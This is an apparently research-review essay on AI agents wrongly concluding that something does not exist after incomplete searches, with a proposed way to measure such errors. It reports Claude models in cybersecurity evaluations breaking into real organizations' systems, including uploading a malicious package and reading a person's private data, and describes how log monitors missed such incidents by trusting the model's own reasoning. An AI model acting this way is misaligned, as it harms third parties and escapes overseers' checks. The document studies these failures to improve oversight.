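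The researchers tested interfaces from 27 vendors but ran agents on only three, so the evidence on agents is also narrower. All the silent empty results in the comparison of vendors came from one of the three. Of the 355 tool calls to the other two, 179 used the vendors' published descriptions, and the rest used schemas that the researchers had improved. Two vendors without the problem are too few to establish that it is rare, but their results do show that a rule stated only in prose isn't enough to cause it.

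Stronger models don't necessarily avoid silent failures. Dip and colleagues gave three GPT-5.6 models documentation for nine real APIs in which they had changed one filter name. The models reported wrong counts in 49% to 76% of runs, compared with none when the documentation was correct. The APIs ignored the misnamed filter, so the counts were too high. The results show that capable models can trust a wrong reply, but not how often they would take an empty reply to mean that something doesn't exist.

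Li and colleagues also have a commercial interest in the subject, which they disclose. They are affiliated with the organization that runs Monid. According to *Monid*, a launch post on Product Hunt, the service sells agents access to more than 200 tools. The post is by a co-founder named Shengkun, evidently the paper's second author, Shengkun Ye. Such a business benefits if checks by an intermediary prevent silent failures. The researchers reply that their results are unflattering to the vendors Monid relies on, and that the audit of public documents doesn't depend on Monid. They have also published the code, the agents' transcripts and an identifier for every call. The whole campaign cost less than $8, so another team could afford to repeat the agent runs with other vendors and with questions not chosen as traps.

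## Incomplete searches found in agent logs and tool audits

SilentProbe mostly used questions chosen because the obvious search would fail. Logs of agents doing other work show whether searches also fail when the questions weren't chosen that way. They also show truncation, which SilentProbe didn't test, where an agent receives only part of a result.

### Five results taken for all of them

WorkBench tests agents on office tasks, using a simulated calendar, inbox, customer list, project board and set of website statistics. When it came out in 2024, the best agent, built on GPT-4, completed 43% of its 690 tasks. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) tested 24 models on a corrected version. The best, Claude Fable 5, completed 97.7%, which leaves about 16 failures. Some of the progress comes from the corrections, since GPT-4 scored 49% on the original version and 57% on the corrected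 one when the researchers ran it on both.

Most of WorkBench's search tools return at most five results, and their descriptions include this limit. In one failure, a model received five calendar events, assumed there were no others, and answered without searching again. Styles and Miller write that search mistakes are less common than in 2024, but that the limit "still occasionally trips up frontier LLMs". They don't give a count.

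The model could have noticed the problem by comparing the number of results with the limit. If a tool that returns up to five results returns exactly five, there may be more, whereas four would mean it had returned them all. Suppose a manager asks whether any meeting next week involves a certain client, and the agent sees five meetings, none of them with that client. The agent is justified in answering "no" only if it has ruled out further meetings that week, even though the search looks successful.

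Knowing the limit doesn't help if the agent has no way around it. Some tasks required agents to assign work to the person with the fewest tasks on a board of 300. No agent could solve these, because the search showed five tasks at a time and no tool listed the people. Styles and Miller raised the limit for that search to 200. They also found that the benchmark's own code mistakenly excluded people with no overdue tasks when calculating who had the fewest.

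The 97.7% probably overstates how well agents would do in a real office. The tasks have been public since 2024, so newer models may have seen them in training, and a real inbox holds far more than WorkBench's 500 emails. WorkBench grades agents by the final state of its databases, so it can't grade an agent's answer to a question such as whether a certain email exists.

### Results cut before they reach the model

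An agent may receive only part of what a tool returns, because the software that runs the model and passes it tool results, often called a harness, may shorten long results to save space. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) examined 720 runs of one harness that kept only the first 6,000 characters of each result. The harness cut 3,827 of 11,189 results, or 34%. Within the cut results, one field reached the model in 99.3% of 742 calls and another in only 4.7%, because fields near the end of a result are cut off. An agent looking for a value in the latter field would nearly always find nothing, even though the tool had returned it.

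Truncation was much rarer in 600 coding-agent runs that Kumar and Pandey (2026) analyzed in *TurnCost*. Only 518 of 56,164 tool results (0.9%) carried a marker showing that the harness had shortened them. These agents used tools designed to return short results, and one of the two harnesses allowed 100,000 characters by default, so how often truncation occurs depends heavily on the software.

Kumar and Pandey also looked at what the agents did next. When the harness added advice to its marker, such as to narrow the query, the agent did so in 76.9% of 468 cases, compared with 44% of the 50 cases with a bare marker. Only one agent ended its run after a marker with advice. These results are good evidence that agents often react when they can see that something is missing, but weaker evidence that the advice made the difference, since the two groups of results may have differed in other ways.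 The logs also don't show whether the agents recovered the missing content correctly.

*Agents Don't Paginate* (Petrova, Mazniak and State, 2026) reports a less encouraging result from logs of coding sessions, in which no agent ever asked for the second part of a truncated response. This is compatible with the earlier finding if agents tend to write a narrower query instead of asking for the next page. A narrower query is often a quicker way to find a particular function in a program, but it is a poor way to establish that something doesn't exist, because it adds another filter and returns only the records that pass it. The next page would show more of the original results without further filtering.

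### A log of eight empty searches

*Opera* (Mei, Hu et al., 2026) describes a system in which a second model, the critic, reads a coding agent's log while the agent works and sends it corrections. In one published case, the agent had to fix a program that counted every web connection as authenticated, and it first needed to find the code that tracked connections.

The agent used grep, a standard program for finding text in files, with an option that limits the search to files in the programming language Go. The version of grep on that machine didn't support the option, and said so once in an error message. But the agent had also started adding an instruction to its commands that discards error messages. A search that failed to run now looked the same as a search that found nothing. The log then went as follows:

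1. Between turns 13 and 21, the agent searched for terms such as "metric" and "StateActive", always with the unsupported option. It also read some unrelated code. Eight searches in all returned nothing.
2. The critic pointed out that the empty results came from the hidden error and said nothing about the code. It suggested a different search program, git grep, and wrote out the command.
3. At turn 22 the agent ran that command and found the right file.
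4. At turn 66 the tests for that part of the program passed.

Changing the search term while keeping the broken option is like rewording "data loss" five times while keeping the condition on "bug". A positive control, such as a search for "package", would have exposed the fault at once. Every Go source file contains that word, so the search should have returned results from every file.

The critic couldn't run commands or open files, so it worked out the cause from the log alone, which still held the one visible error message. If the agent had discarded errors from its first command onward, the log would have contained only empty results, and neither model would have had that clue.

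The agent solved the task with the critic's help and failed all three attempts without it. The critic also corrected two later mistakes in the successful run, so the search correction may not have been enough by itself. Mei and colleagues chose the case to illustrate how their system works, and corrections about searching were rare. For one of the four models they tested, about 80% of corrections were about how the agent edited code.

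This agent kept looking instead of reporting that the code didn't exist, probably because the task implied that it did. A user who asks whether a program tracks connections at all gives no such hint, so an agent might treat eight empty searches as plenty of evidence for "no".

### An audit of fifteen scientific tools

Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, looked for silent failures in ToolUniverse, a collection that gives agents access to scientific databases and software. A database usually has a website for people and an API for programs, and a small program called a wrapper presents the API to the agent as a tool. Each of these layers can lose records or details that the previous one had.

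The researchers sampled 63 databases and other resources at random. For each one, a language model read the documentation, release notes and bug reports, and listed places where the website, API and wrapper seemed to disagree. It also wrote test questions for each suspected failure. An agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, a small model, answered the questions, and another agent judged whether the failure had occurred. Two of the researchers then rechecked 198 test cases from 15 of the resources and confirmed 91 failures.

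The 91 failures are 46% of the suspected failures that were checked, so the figure doesn't measure how often ordinary tool calls fail. Singh and colleagues warn against treating it as typical. The paper also describes the 15 resources inconsistently, in one place as randomly selected and in another as chosen because they had documented candidate failures.

Of the 91 failures, 52 arose in the API and 25 in the wrapper. Only a few came from the agent misinterpreting what it received. This is partly because the audit compared each website's documentation with its API, which is a good way to find gaps in the API. Some of the labels are also debatable. In one case the paper attributes to the agent's interpretation, the wrapper had left out the field the agent needed. Still, the audit shows many cases in which a more capable model would have had the same problem, because the information never reached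 it.

The search tool for the Electron Microscopy Data Bank (EMDB), an archive of molecular structures with more than 61,000 entries, returns at most 1,000 entries. Suppose an agent runs a broad search, receives 1,000 entries with no note that there are more, and finds none from a particular laboratory. If it reports that the archive has nothing from that laboratory, it has made a claim about the whole archive after seeing less than 2% of it. Singh and colleagues call this silent amplification. The limit does little harm until the agent treats the partial result as complete. In a related failure, an agent searching the European Union's register of clinical trials misjudged whether its results were complete because they were split across several pages.

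Other failures could lead directly to a false absence conclusion:

- On ClinicalTrials.gov, the US trial register, an agent had to find studies with "FDAAA 801 violations", which concern a law on reporting trial results. It searched for that whole phrase and got nothing. According to the paper, the correct query was "FDAAA 801".
- CIViC, a database of genetic variants in cancer, has a website search that can include the subtypes of a disease. The API doesn't offer the same feature, so a search for the broader disease may miss evidence filed under a subtype.
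- Expression Atlas, a database of gene activity, uses different identifiers on its website and in its API. The tool couldn't find an experiment by the identifier E-MTAB-5214.
- BiGG, a database of metabolic models, shows the organism for one model on its website, but the API returns a blank for it.

The agent usually told the user about obvious failures, such as a refused login. It often said nothing about results that might be incomplete.

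### Stopping before the search is finished

An agent with working tools can still stop searching too soon. In *When Is Enough Not Enough?*, Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 215 questions whose answers had to satisfy at least three separate conditions. They used a language model to follow each agent's log and record whether the search results supported each condition and whether the agent believed it was met. They call an answer underverified if the results contradict or fail to support at least one condition. An underverified answer can still happen to be true, just as an agent can be right that something does not exist even when its search did not justify that conclusion.

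Even the best unmodified agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, gave underverified answers to 52.1% of the questions. The worst, ASearcher, did so for 94.9%. Tongyi DeepResearch answered 56.7% of the questions correctly, but about a third of those answers were underverified (19.1% of all questions). The agents were open models, much weaker than the best agents of late 2026. Human reviewers checked 30 of the evaluating model's verdicts, and a majority agreed with the model every time. But all 30 came from runs with fewer than six rounds of tool use, so the check is weak evidence that the verdicts are accurate for long searches.

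Two of the four failure patterns in the paper resemble an incomplete search for something that may not exist. In a premature exit, the agent never addresses one of the conditions. This happened in 33% of cases for Tongyi DeepResearch and 55% for a simpler agent built on gpt-oss-20b. In stagnation, the agent's last three steps add nothing while a condition remains unverified. This happened in 40% and 34% of cases, respectively. One run could show both patterns.

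One agent had to find the rabbi who had worked for two congregations, one in Philadelphia and one in West Hartford, Connecticut. It learned that Stephen Fuchs had led the West Hartford congregation, and then searched repeatedly for his name together with the Philadelphia congregation's. It found a page that mentioned both the Philadelphia congregation and a wedding at which Fuchs officiated, and answered "Fuchs". The correct answer was Abraham Feldman. The agent had filtered its searches by its guess, and searches for Fuchs were unlikely to bring up pages about Feldman. If the question had been whether any rabbi had worked for both congregations, an agent that failed to connect Fuchs with Philadelphia might have answered "no".

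In another run, which used a tracker that told the agent which conditions the evidence supported, the agent searched for both congregations without naming a rabbi and found Feldman. For an agent built on the larger gpt-oss-120b, the tracker reduced underverified answers from 76.3% to 49.8% and raised accuracy from 39.1% to 50.7%. Making the same agent continue, with a reminder to check every condition, reduced underverified answers almost as much but raised accuracy only to 41.3%. The tracker hardly helped Tongyi DeepResearch, whose underverified answers fell from 52.1% to 51.4%.

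### Where the agent's queries come from

*LiveBrowseComp* (Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much agents rely on their own guesses when they search by tracing the key information in each query to its first appearance in the log. For every model traced, more than half of the queries used information from the model's own reasoning instead of from search results. The share rose above 60% later in the search. When a search returned a document supporting the right answer, the agents used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

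Starting from a guess is reasonable, since a person looking for reports of data loss also has to think of words to search for. But the agents seldom changed direction in response to the results. Fan and colleagues write that after a failed search, agents often just rephrased the previous query, which leaves any wrong assumption behind it in place.

Fan and colleagues also removed every document that supported a correct answer and let the agents search the rest. On average, the six models answered 6.2% of questions correctly in at least one of four attempts, compared with 26.1% without search. The researchers conclude that searching documents that lack supporting evidence leads agents away from correct answers they already knew.

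Different instructions may explain part of the drop. Without search, models were instructed to make their best guess when uncertain. With the standard search prompt, they were instructed to cross-check sources and avoid unsupported speculation. An agent that found no support and said so would have followed that prompt and still scored zero, so the scores don't separate agents that correctly reported finding nothing from those that gave a wrong answer.

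The tracing also used questions from an existing benchmark, many of which the models could answer from memory. Fan and colleagues then wrote 335 questions that depended on obscure events from the previous 90 days. Without search, every model scored below 2%. With search, 11 models scored 28% to 43%, compared with 51% to 77% on the older benchmark, even though people solved about 30% of each set. An agent searching a company's support tickets is closer to the situation with the new questions, because it has no memory of the tickets. The query tracing doesn't cover the new questions, so it can't show whether agents guess less when they can't answer from memory.

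### Why these logs don't give a rate

Logs and audits can show how a search failed and in which layer. But none of these studies collected every absence conclusion in a set of runs and checked whether the searches supported each one, so they can't measure how often such conclusions are unsound. A count of failures doesn't give a rate without the total. Finding 20 unsound absence conclusions in a month of logs would mean a rate of 1% if the agents drew 2,000 such conclusions, but 40% if they drew 50.

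The failures are also difficult to find. Kumar and Pandey could count 518 truncated results because the harness had marked them, but they couldn't have counted them this way if the tool had cut its results silently. In the *Opera* log, once the error message was hidden, the searches looked like valid searches for words that weren't in the code. Often, a reviewer can tell the difference only by rerunning the search without the suspected filter on the data as it was at the time.

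Kumar and Pandey used a collection of logs assembled for training models. It excluded runs in which the agent reached its step limit, so it would not include failures in which an agent repeated an empty search until it ran out of steps.

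## Case reports from safety reviews and automated research

AI companies search their own logs for signs that a model did something dangerous, and outsiders can rarely check the results. In July 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, searched its logs for such signs and reported three incidents, but it missed a fourth.

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review that followed. On July 23, Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of tests in which Claude tries to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left some machines connected. By the next day,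 Anthropic had found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude got into real organizations' systems. It announced them on July 30, after reviewing 141,006 runs "where Claude could have obtained internet access".

Anthropic (2026) reported the fourth incident in an alignment assessment published in September. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had used a password it found to gain control of a third party's system, where it read one person's private information. The July search had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while assembling material for METR, which evaluates AI models and was preparing an independent investigation. Anthropic then scanned the transcripts and found the January incident.

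### Missed, not out of scope

The January run was a cybersecurity evaluation in the same outside partner's test environment as the other three incidents, and the model reached the internet by a route that another model used in one of them. Anthropic had set out to review its cybersecurity evaluations for this kind of access, so the run was in scope, but the search did not find it.

It is less clear where the search failed. In September Anthropic described the 141,006 transcripts as those in which "we believed" Claude could have obtained internet access, and said that the scan "relied on an agentic search", meaning that an AI agent did the searching. The agent may have left the missed transcripts out of this set, or they may have been in it and the agent either didn't open them or didn't recognize what they contained. The remark that they "also turned out to have internet access" fits the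 first explanation better. If that explanation is correct, even a perfect reading of all 141,006 transcripts would not have revealed the fourth incident.

Anthropic didn't publish the agent's queries or explain the miss, but the transcripts suggest one way a search could have gone wrong. In two of the three incidents reported in July, Claude repeatedly described the internet it had reached as simulated. In the January run it never did so, and only 1% of its reasoning passages raised the possibility that it was attacking an unrelated third party. A search for that kind of language would have worked better on the incidents already found than on the January run. But the agent missed a whole set of transcripts, which suggests a common cause, such as a mistaken belief that certain tests had no internet connection.

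The July announcement gave the number of incidents found and the number of runs reviewed, and both figures can still be correct. It didn't state that there were no other incidents, but it did state that "the earliest incidents date to April", which is true only if no incident happened before April. That was a false absence conclusion. In a letter of September 2, Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, repeated the April date from Anthropic's reply to an earlier letter and complained that the incident had gone undetected for about three months, although the January incident had gone undetected for about seven.

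The same letter objected that Anthropic had not fully answered which period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered, or whether it could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. People outside the company would need to know what the runs covered to judge any claim that there were no other incidents.

Anthropic said it used an agent because of the number of transcripts and because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. At one minute each, reading all 141,006 transcripts would take a person 2,350 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Four days after the review began, Anthropic started notifying the three affected organizations, and the two it could reach had not noticed the intrusions. A quick search that finds real break-ins is valuable even if it misses others, but it can't show that there were no others.

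### What the wider scan could rule out

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, as well as transcripts from training environments, many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, and subagents (models that carry out parts of a task for another model). Anthropic first filtered for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) for Claude to review. The scan found the four known incidents again and "no other cases of similar or worse severity".

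This is much stronger evidence than the July search, because it covers far more records and doesn't depend on a list of tests that Anthropic believed to be connected. But the assessment gives no miss rate for either scan. The only reported test of the wider scan is that it found the four known incidents again, a relative recall of four out of four. Even if those four were a random sample of all such incidents, true recall could be as low as 47% at the 95% confidence level. They weren't a random sample, because all four came from one partner's evaluations and Anthropic already knew about them when it began the scan.

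The first stage excluded about 472 million transcripts, which Claude never reviewed. Filtering for addresses makes sense for checking whether a model reached the internet, but it would miss an incident if the log had lost the part of a tool's output that contained the address. If the excluded transcripts hid one such incident, a random sample of a million of them would have only about a 0.2% chance of including it.

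The second stage could miss an incident because the model doing the reading accepted the explanation in the transcript. Anthropic found this problem when it tested a different system, the monitor that checks logs of its internal model use, on the three incidents from July. In the most worrying one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions and would probably have missed the incident, because the model kept describing the environment as simulated in its written reasoning. When Anthropic removed that reasoning from the transcript, the monitor flagged about 50%. The monitor would have caught another incident, but probably only because the model in that case eventually noticed and described the harm it had caused.

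Misses like these depend on what the model wrote about its own conduct, so they are not random. When a model concludes that its actions are harmless, the reader of its account is more likely to conclude the same. The wider scan found the Mythos 5 incident, so its reader wasn't misled in that case, but one success doesn't show how often the scan would find incidents nobody knows about.

Anthropic has measured how many true alerts are lost when a second stage filters the alerts from its routine monitoring. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a blog commentary on the company's August 2026 report about the risks of its models, this stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185 but also discards many true alerts, and in two cases it lost most of them. thezvi considers this probably acceptable if the losses are random, because enough true alerts would remain to reveal a problem,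 but worrying if they follow a pattern. That reasoning works for behavior that recurs, but a one-time break-in may produce only a few alerts, so even random losses could hide it.

The routine monitoring also covers only part of some kinds of traffic. According to the commentary's condensed version of the report, one monitor covers a 25% sample of the prompts and completions in which a coding agent might take an impactful action. If each action is sampled independently, an incident with one action has a 25% chance of being sampled, while an incident with ten has a 94% chance of having at least one action sampled. Finding nothing with this monitor is therefore better evidence against long attacks than against brief ones.

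### "We found none" and "there were none"

Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* on August 31, 2026, between the two incident reports. The company had run automated monitors over transcripts of recent internal evaluations of unreleased models, looking for cases in which a model exploited a flaw in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. Anthropic reported finding "no examples", in evaluations run inside its own sandbox tooling, of a model breaking the boundary to reach external resources it was not supposed to access.

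The four known incidents don't contradict this statement, because they happened in an outside partner's environment and the models used connections that someone had left open instead of breaking through a barrier. The statement's conditions are a strength because they keep the claim close to the records the monitors read, but they also make the statement easy to misquote. Someone who remembers only that Anthropic "found no examples" of models getting out would have the wrong idea.

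The next claim is less careful. The monitors found that models had used various sandbox misconfigurations, but "none of these resulted in a compromise of systems outside the sandbox". This claim omits the words "we found", so it describes what happened rather than what the monitors detected. It may well be true, but monitoring can support it only if the transcripts show what each use of a misconfiguration led to and the monitors notice it.

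The September assessment states the same result in both forms. Its introduction says that "at no point did Claude attempt to coordinate with other agents", while a later summary says that Anthropic "found no evidence of coordination". The difference matters less here than it would for 481 million transcripts, because the claim covers seven runs and Anthropic's researchers studied the first three incidents closely. They used the models' reasoning and answers to follow-up questions, as well as tests that replayed parts of the transcripts. They examined the fourth incident only in a preliminary way.

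The phrase "no other cases of similar or worse severity" doesn't rule out milder cases, so it doesn't show that no other model reached a real system without permission. The assessment doesn't report how many milder cases the wider scan found or explain how the reviewers decided that a case was less severe than the four incidents.

### Flags that nobody recorded

A search of complete transcripts can be repeated with a better filter, but a search of a list of flagged transcripts depends on whether the software recorded the flags. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a failure to record flags, quoting the August 2026 risk report.

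Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that block conversations likely to help someone make a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, this protection was off on the platforms where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting intended only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. According to the report, flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms".

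Anyone who checked the review records for dangerous conversations on these platforms would have found none, even if contractors had held thousands. The detection probability was zero, so the empty list was no evidence either way. If the classifiers were still assessing the traffic, the missing records were missing not at random, because a conversation's dangerous content should have put it on the list. The Next Web also writes that the classifiers did not run on this traffic, in which case there were no flags to lose.

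The raw transcripts still existed, so Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that people had sent during the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them. Of the remaining 440, all but 62 came from red-teaming, in which people test a model by trying to get harmful answers. Staff read those 62 and 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

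The small sample of red-teaming transcripts matters because, according to the report, someone with bad intentions could probably have gotten a red-teaming job at one of Anthropic's vendors. If the 30 came from the 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts, finding no misuse among them is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with misuse in up to about 35 of the 378. The account also describes no check of the transcripts that Claude Sonnet 5 left unflagged. If Anthropic knows how many red-teaming conversations sought dangerous biological information, it could have estimated the model's recall from the share of them that the model flagged. That estimate might be too high for real misuse, since someone with bad intentions has more reason to sound innocent than a red-teamer does.

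Anthropic wrote that the gap suggests "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Its February 2026 risk report had not considered the contractor platforms, and the company has since raised the risk level it gave in that report from "very low" to "low".

### Models that ruled out the real internet

Two of the three models in the July incidents concluded that they were not on the real internet. One was an unreleased research model whose target had shut down partway through the exercise. It spent about 50,000 tokens (fragments of text, each usually shorter than a word) testing whether the internet it could reach was real. The model looked for a well-known public storage location, failed to find it, and counted that as one sign of a simulation. It concluded that it was inside a replica of the whole internet and later broke into a real company's system.

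Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from this period to a separate copy of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copy judged that 66% of the evidence pointed to the real internet, while the original had interpreted only 31% that way. When copies of Mythos 5 saw its tool results one at a time, they judged that 79% came from real systems, but in its reasoning during the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly concluded this for only about 1%.

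Some of this difference is reasonable. The original models' prompt said there was no internet access, and a model that sees a single web page in isolation has less reason to suspect a simulation. Anthropic also notes that the comparison is uneven, because the research model's figure covers only the period when it was debating the question, which Mythos 5 hardly did. But the original models should have trusted the prompt's statement less as contrary evidence accumulated. Mythos 5 instead took signs that its environment was real as proof of how elaborate the simulation was. When real security scanners installed its package, it treated them as scripted characters in the exercise.

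Both cases show that an agent's starting assumption can determine how it interprets results, though neither model had filtered a table and received zero rows. The same danger arises when an agent interprets an empty search that it designed. The research model also repeated its error when Anthropic replayed the period of testing, deciding 75% of the time that the internet was simulated.

### When a research system calls an idea new

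Some AI systems propose research ideas, search the literature and report which ideas are new. "New" is an absence conclusion, because it means no earlier work contains the idea. It is also unusually broad, since an unpublished thesis or a paper in another language can refute it. No single index covers all earlier work, so a search can support only a narrower claim, such as that the system found no match in a certain database with certain terms.

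Choosing search terms is a greater problem here than it is for support tickets. Suppose a system proposes to train an image classifier faster by skipping pictures the classifier already gets right, and names the method "mastery skipping". A search for that name returns nothing, although researchers have long used closely related methods under names such as "hard example mining". Earlier papers would almost never contain a name the system had just made up, even if they described the same idea, so the empty result doesn't show whether the idea is new. The lawyers who searched IBM's document system, by contrast, chose words they expected the documents to contain.

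Experts can test claims that an idea is new by looking for earlier work themselves. If a system calls 40 ideas new and experts find that ten already existed, at least 25% of the claims were false. The other 30 remain unsettled because the experts' searches can miss papers too. The percentage also depends on how similar an earlier paper must be to count as a match. Experts might disagree, for example, about whether an idea that combines two known methods is new.

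A single match shows much less. If a researcher recognizes their own published method in a system's list of discoveries, the system's claim that the idea was new is false, but the match doesn't show how many of its other claims are false. Such cases are also more likely to come to light when the method is well known, because more people might recognize it. An idea from an obscure paper can pass as new for years, and literature searches are also most likely to miss that kind of paper.

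## How to measure the rate of unsound absence conclusions

The design below is a proposed way to measure how often an agent's absence conclusions are false and how often they are unsound. Researchers already use its parts separately. The numbers in the worked example are invented.

### Three versions of each task

The unit of measurement is a single absence conclusion, not a task or a tool call. If an agent searches ten times and then answers "no", that counts as one conclusion. A report that lists five documents as nonexistent contains five.

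To test an agent that looks for reports of data loss, the evaluator makes three copies of the table of 10,000 tickets. They differ in a single ticket:

- In the hidden version, the ticket reports data loss in a way that common filters miss. It reads "my files are gone", and its category is "incident".
- In the easy version, common filters catch the ticket. It contains the phrase "data loss", and its category is "bug".
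- In the absent version, a complaint about a bill takes the ticket's place, and no ticket reports data loss.

The agent gets the same question each time and isn't told which copy it is searching. As with the pairs in CROWN-QA, an agent that always gives the same answer can't do well. Existing tests tend to lack the hidden version. For instance, Chandradevan and colleagues run each question with and without the passages that answer it, but they keep only questions whose passages their search tool can retrieve.

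The absent version should still contain tickets that look relevant, such as requests for better backups, because misleading text can lead a model to answer when it should decline. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models that answered from supplied passages. Models that reliably declined to answer when the evidence was missing answered in up to 74% of cases when they saw a fluent but wrong passage.

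The evaluator must also confirm that the agent could have found the hidden ticket by some route. *The Era by Eon Benchmark* (2026) tests agents on simulated business software. It includes an audit that found defects by rereading each checked fact through the agent's own tools, and that rejects questions that would penalize a correct agent.

### Replaying the agent's queries

After each run, the evaluator reruns the agent's logged queries on the complete table. Because the evaluator knows which tickets are relevant, they can calculate recall exactly, whereas lawyers and systematic reviewers have to estimate it. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) uses a similar method, matching the documents that agents retrieved to human relevance labels on a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. *Self-Evolving Search Index* (2026) reports the resulting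 figure for the same collection as "evidence recall", the share of labeled documents that an agent retrieved over its whole run.

Replaying the queries can also show why the agent missed a ticket:

- If no query matches the ticket, the agent's filters excluded it.
- If a query matches the ticket on replay but the logged result lacks it, the tool or the harness lost it.
- If the ticket is in the logged result, the agent overlooked it.

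Zhang, Roth and Wolfson (2026), in *MExAS*, measured exact recall for agents that chose how to search. The agents had to find every document of a certain kind in ten labeled collections of legal, medical, programming and fact-checking documents. Two OpenAI models found 63% and 70% of the matching documents on average, and Claude Opus 5.5 found 82%. All three did much better when they only had to classify a sample of 100 documents, with average F1 scores of 93% to 94%, which suggests that misreading caused few of the misses. The OpenAI agents rarely warned that their results might be incomplete, even when they had reviewed less than half of a collection. Every task had many documents to find, so the study doesn't show how often an agent would miss the only matching document, or what it would say if there were none.

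Recall is undefined in the absent version, but the evaluator can replay the queries from that run on the hidden and easy copies. Until a search returned the extra ticket, the agent would have seen nearly the same results and had the same reasons for its next query, so the replay shows whether its search would have found the ticket. The evaluator can estimate the detection probability by repeating this with 20 differently worded tickets, added one at a time. If the queries find 12 of the 20, the probability of finding a single ticket of that kind is about 0.6.

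### Scoring truth, support and hedging separately

The version of the table determines whether a "no" is true. A person or program should then judge from the log whether the search supports that answer, without knowing which version the agent had. The strictest standard is the two-part test of completeness and scope. *DRNOISE* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, has a similar completeness rule. Few searches would pass the two-part test, so the evaluator might also accept a measured detection probability above some threshold, such as 0.95. The evaluator should publish the threshold because it affects the unsound rate.

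*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) comes closest to this design. It includes 39 questions about whether something happened at a simulated company, such as whether staff wrote a report after an incident, with a balance of events that happened and events that didn't. For each question, the test lists places the agent should check. In one case, DeepSeek-V4-Pro denied that a page on the list existed without ever opening it. Two other models, which saw only the question and answer and not the search log, rated the answer 0.90 and 0.85 out of 1. This shows that an unsupported answer can look well supported, but it is little evidence of how well models grade when they can see the log.

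GroundEval then combines the two scores, weighting the answer at 0.30 and the search path at 0.70. A false "no" after a flawless search could therefore score 0.70, and a lucky guess 0.30. The combined score may be reasonable for ranking agents, but it doesn't show how many conclusions were false and how many were unsound.

Hedging needs its own score because it changes what the user learns. In SilentProbe, agents hedged roughly a third of their false statements of absence. The evaluator should also distinguish a vague hedge, such as "the data may be limited", from an answer that states what the agent searched for. "I found no bug tickets containing the phrase 'data loss'" accurately reports a search and makes no claim about tickets without that phrase.

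### A worked example

Suppose the agent attempts 100 tasks, each in a hidden, an easy and an absent version, for 300 runs in total. It answers "no" in 30 hidden, 2 easy and 90 absent runs. It had checked that its search covered the whole question in 40 of those 90 absent runs, but in none of the runs where its "no" was false.

| Version | Tasks | "No" answers | False | Unsound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
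| Hidden | 100 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Easy | 100 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Absent | 100 | 90 | 0 | 50 |
| Total | 300 | 122 | 32 | 82 |

Of the 122 absence conclusions, 32 are false (26%) and 82 are unsound (67%). Fifty of the unsound conclusions are true, but the agent's searches didn't justify them.

The same 32 errors are 11% of all 300 tasks and 16% of the 200 tasks in which the ticket existed. The share of absence conclusions that are wrong is the most useful figure for someone deciding whether to trust a "no", but it can mislead when used alone to compare agents. An agent that answers "unknown" 299 times and "no" once, wrongly, has a false rate of 100%. An evaluator should also report how often the agent reached any conclusion and how often it found the ticket.

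### From the test to a deployment

The test has equal numbers of each version, but real work doesn't. Suppose that at one company, the thing a user asks about is hidden in 5% of tasks, easy to find in 45% and absent in 50%. If the agent behaves as it did in the test, 1,000 tasks would give these results:

| Version | Tasks | "No" answers | False | Unsound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 50 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
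| Easy | 450 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Absent | 500 | 450 | 0 | 250 |
| Total | 1,000 | 474 | 24 | 274 |

Now 24 of 474 conclusions are false, or about 5%. In general, if w is the share of tasks of each kind and a is the agent's chance of answering "no" on that kind, the false share is

(w_hidden × a_hidden + w_easy × a_easy) / (w_hidden × a_hidden + w_easy × a_easy + w_absent × a_absent)

An evaluator who had run only the hidden version could have reported that 30% of tasks ended in a false "no", or that 100% of the agent's absence conclusions were false. Both figures would be correct for those tasks, but the company could not learn from either that about one "no" in twenty is false. SilentProbe's 41% rate of false statements of absence has the same limitation, because it was measured mostly on trap questions.

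The unsound share falls much less, from 67% to 58%, because most of the unsound conclusions come from absent tasks and happen to be true. If hidden records became more common, with 20% of tasks hidden and 30% easy, the false share would rise to 13% even if the agent behaved the same way.

The hidden share is the hardest weight to estimate because it consists of records that searches tend to miss. For a small collection, the company could randomly sample its users' questions and have a cheap model read every document for each one. Zhang and colleagues tried such a model, and it found 81% of the relevant documents, so even reading everything would leave some records hidden.

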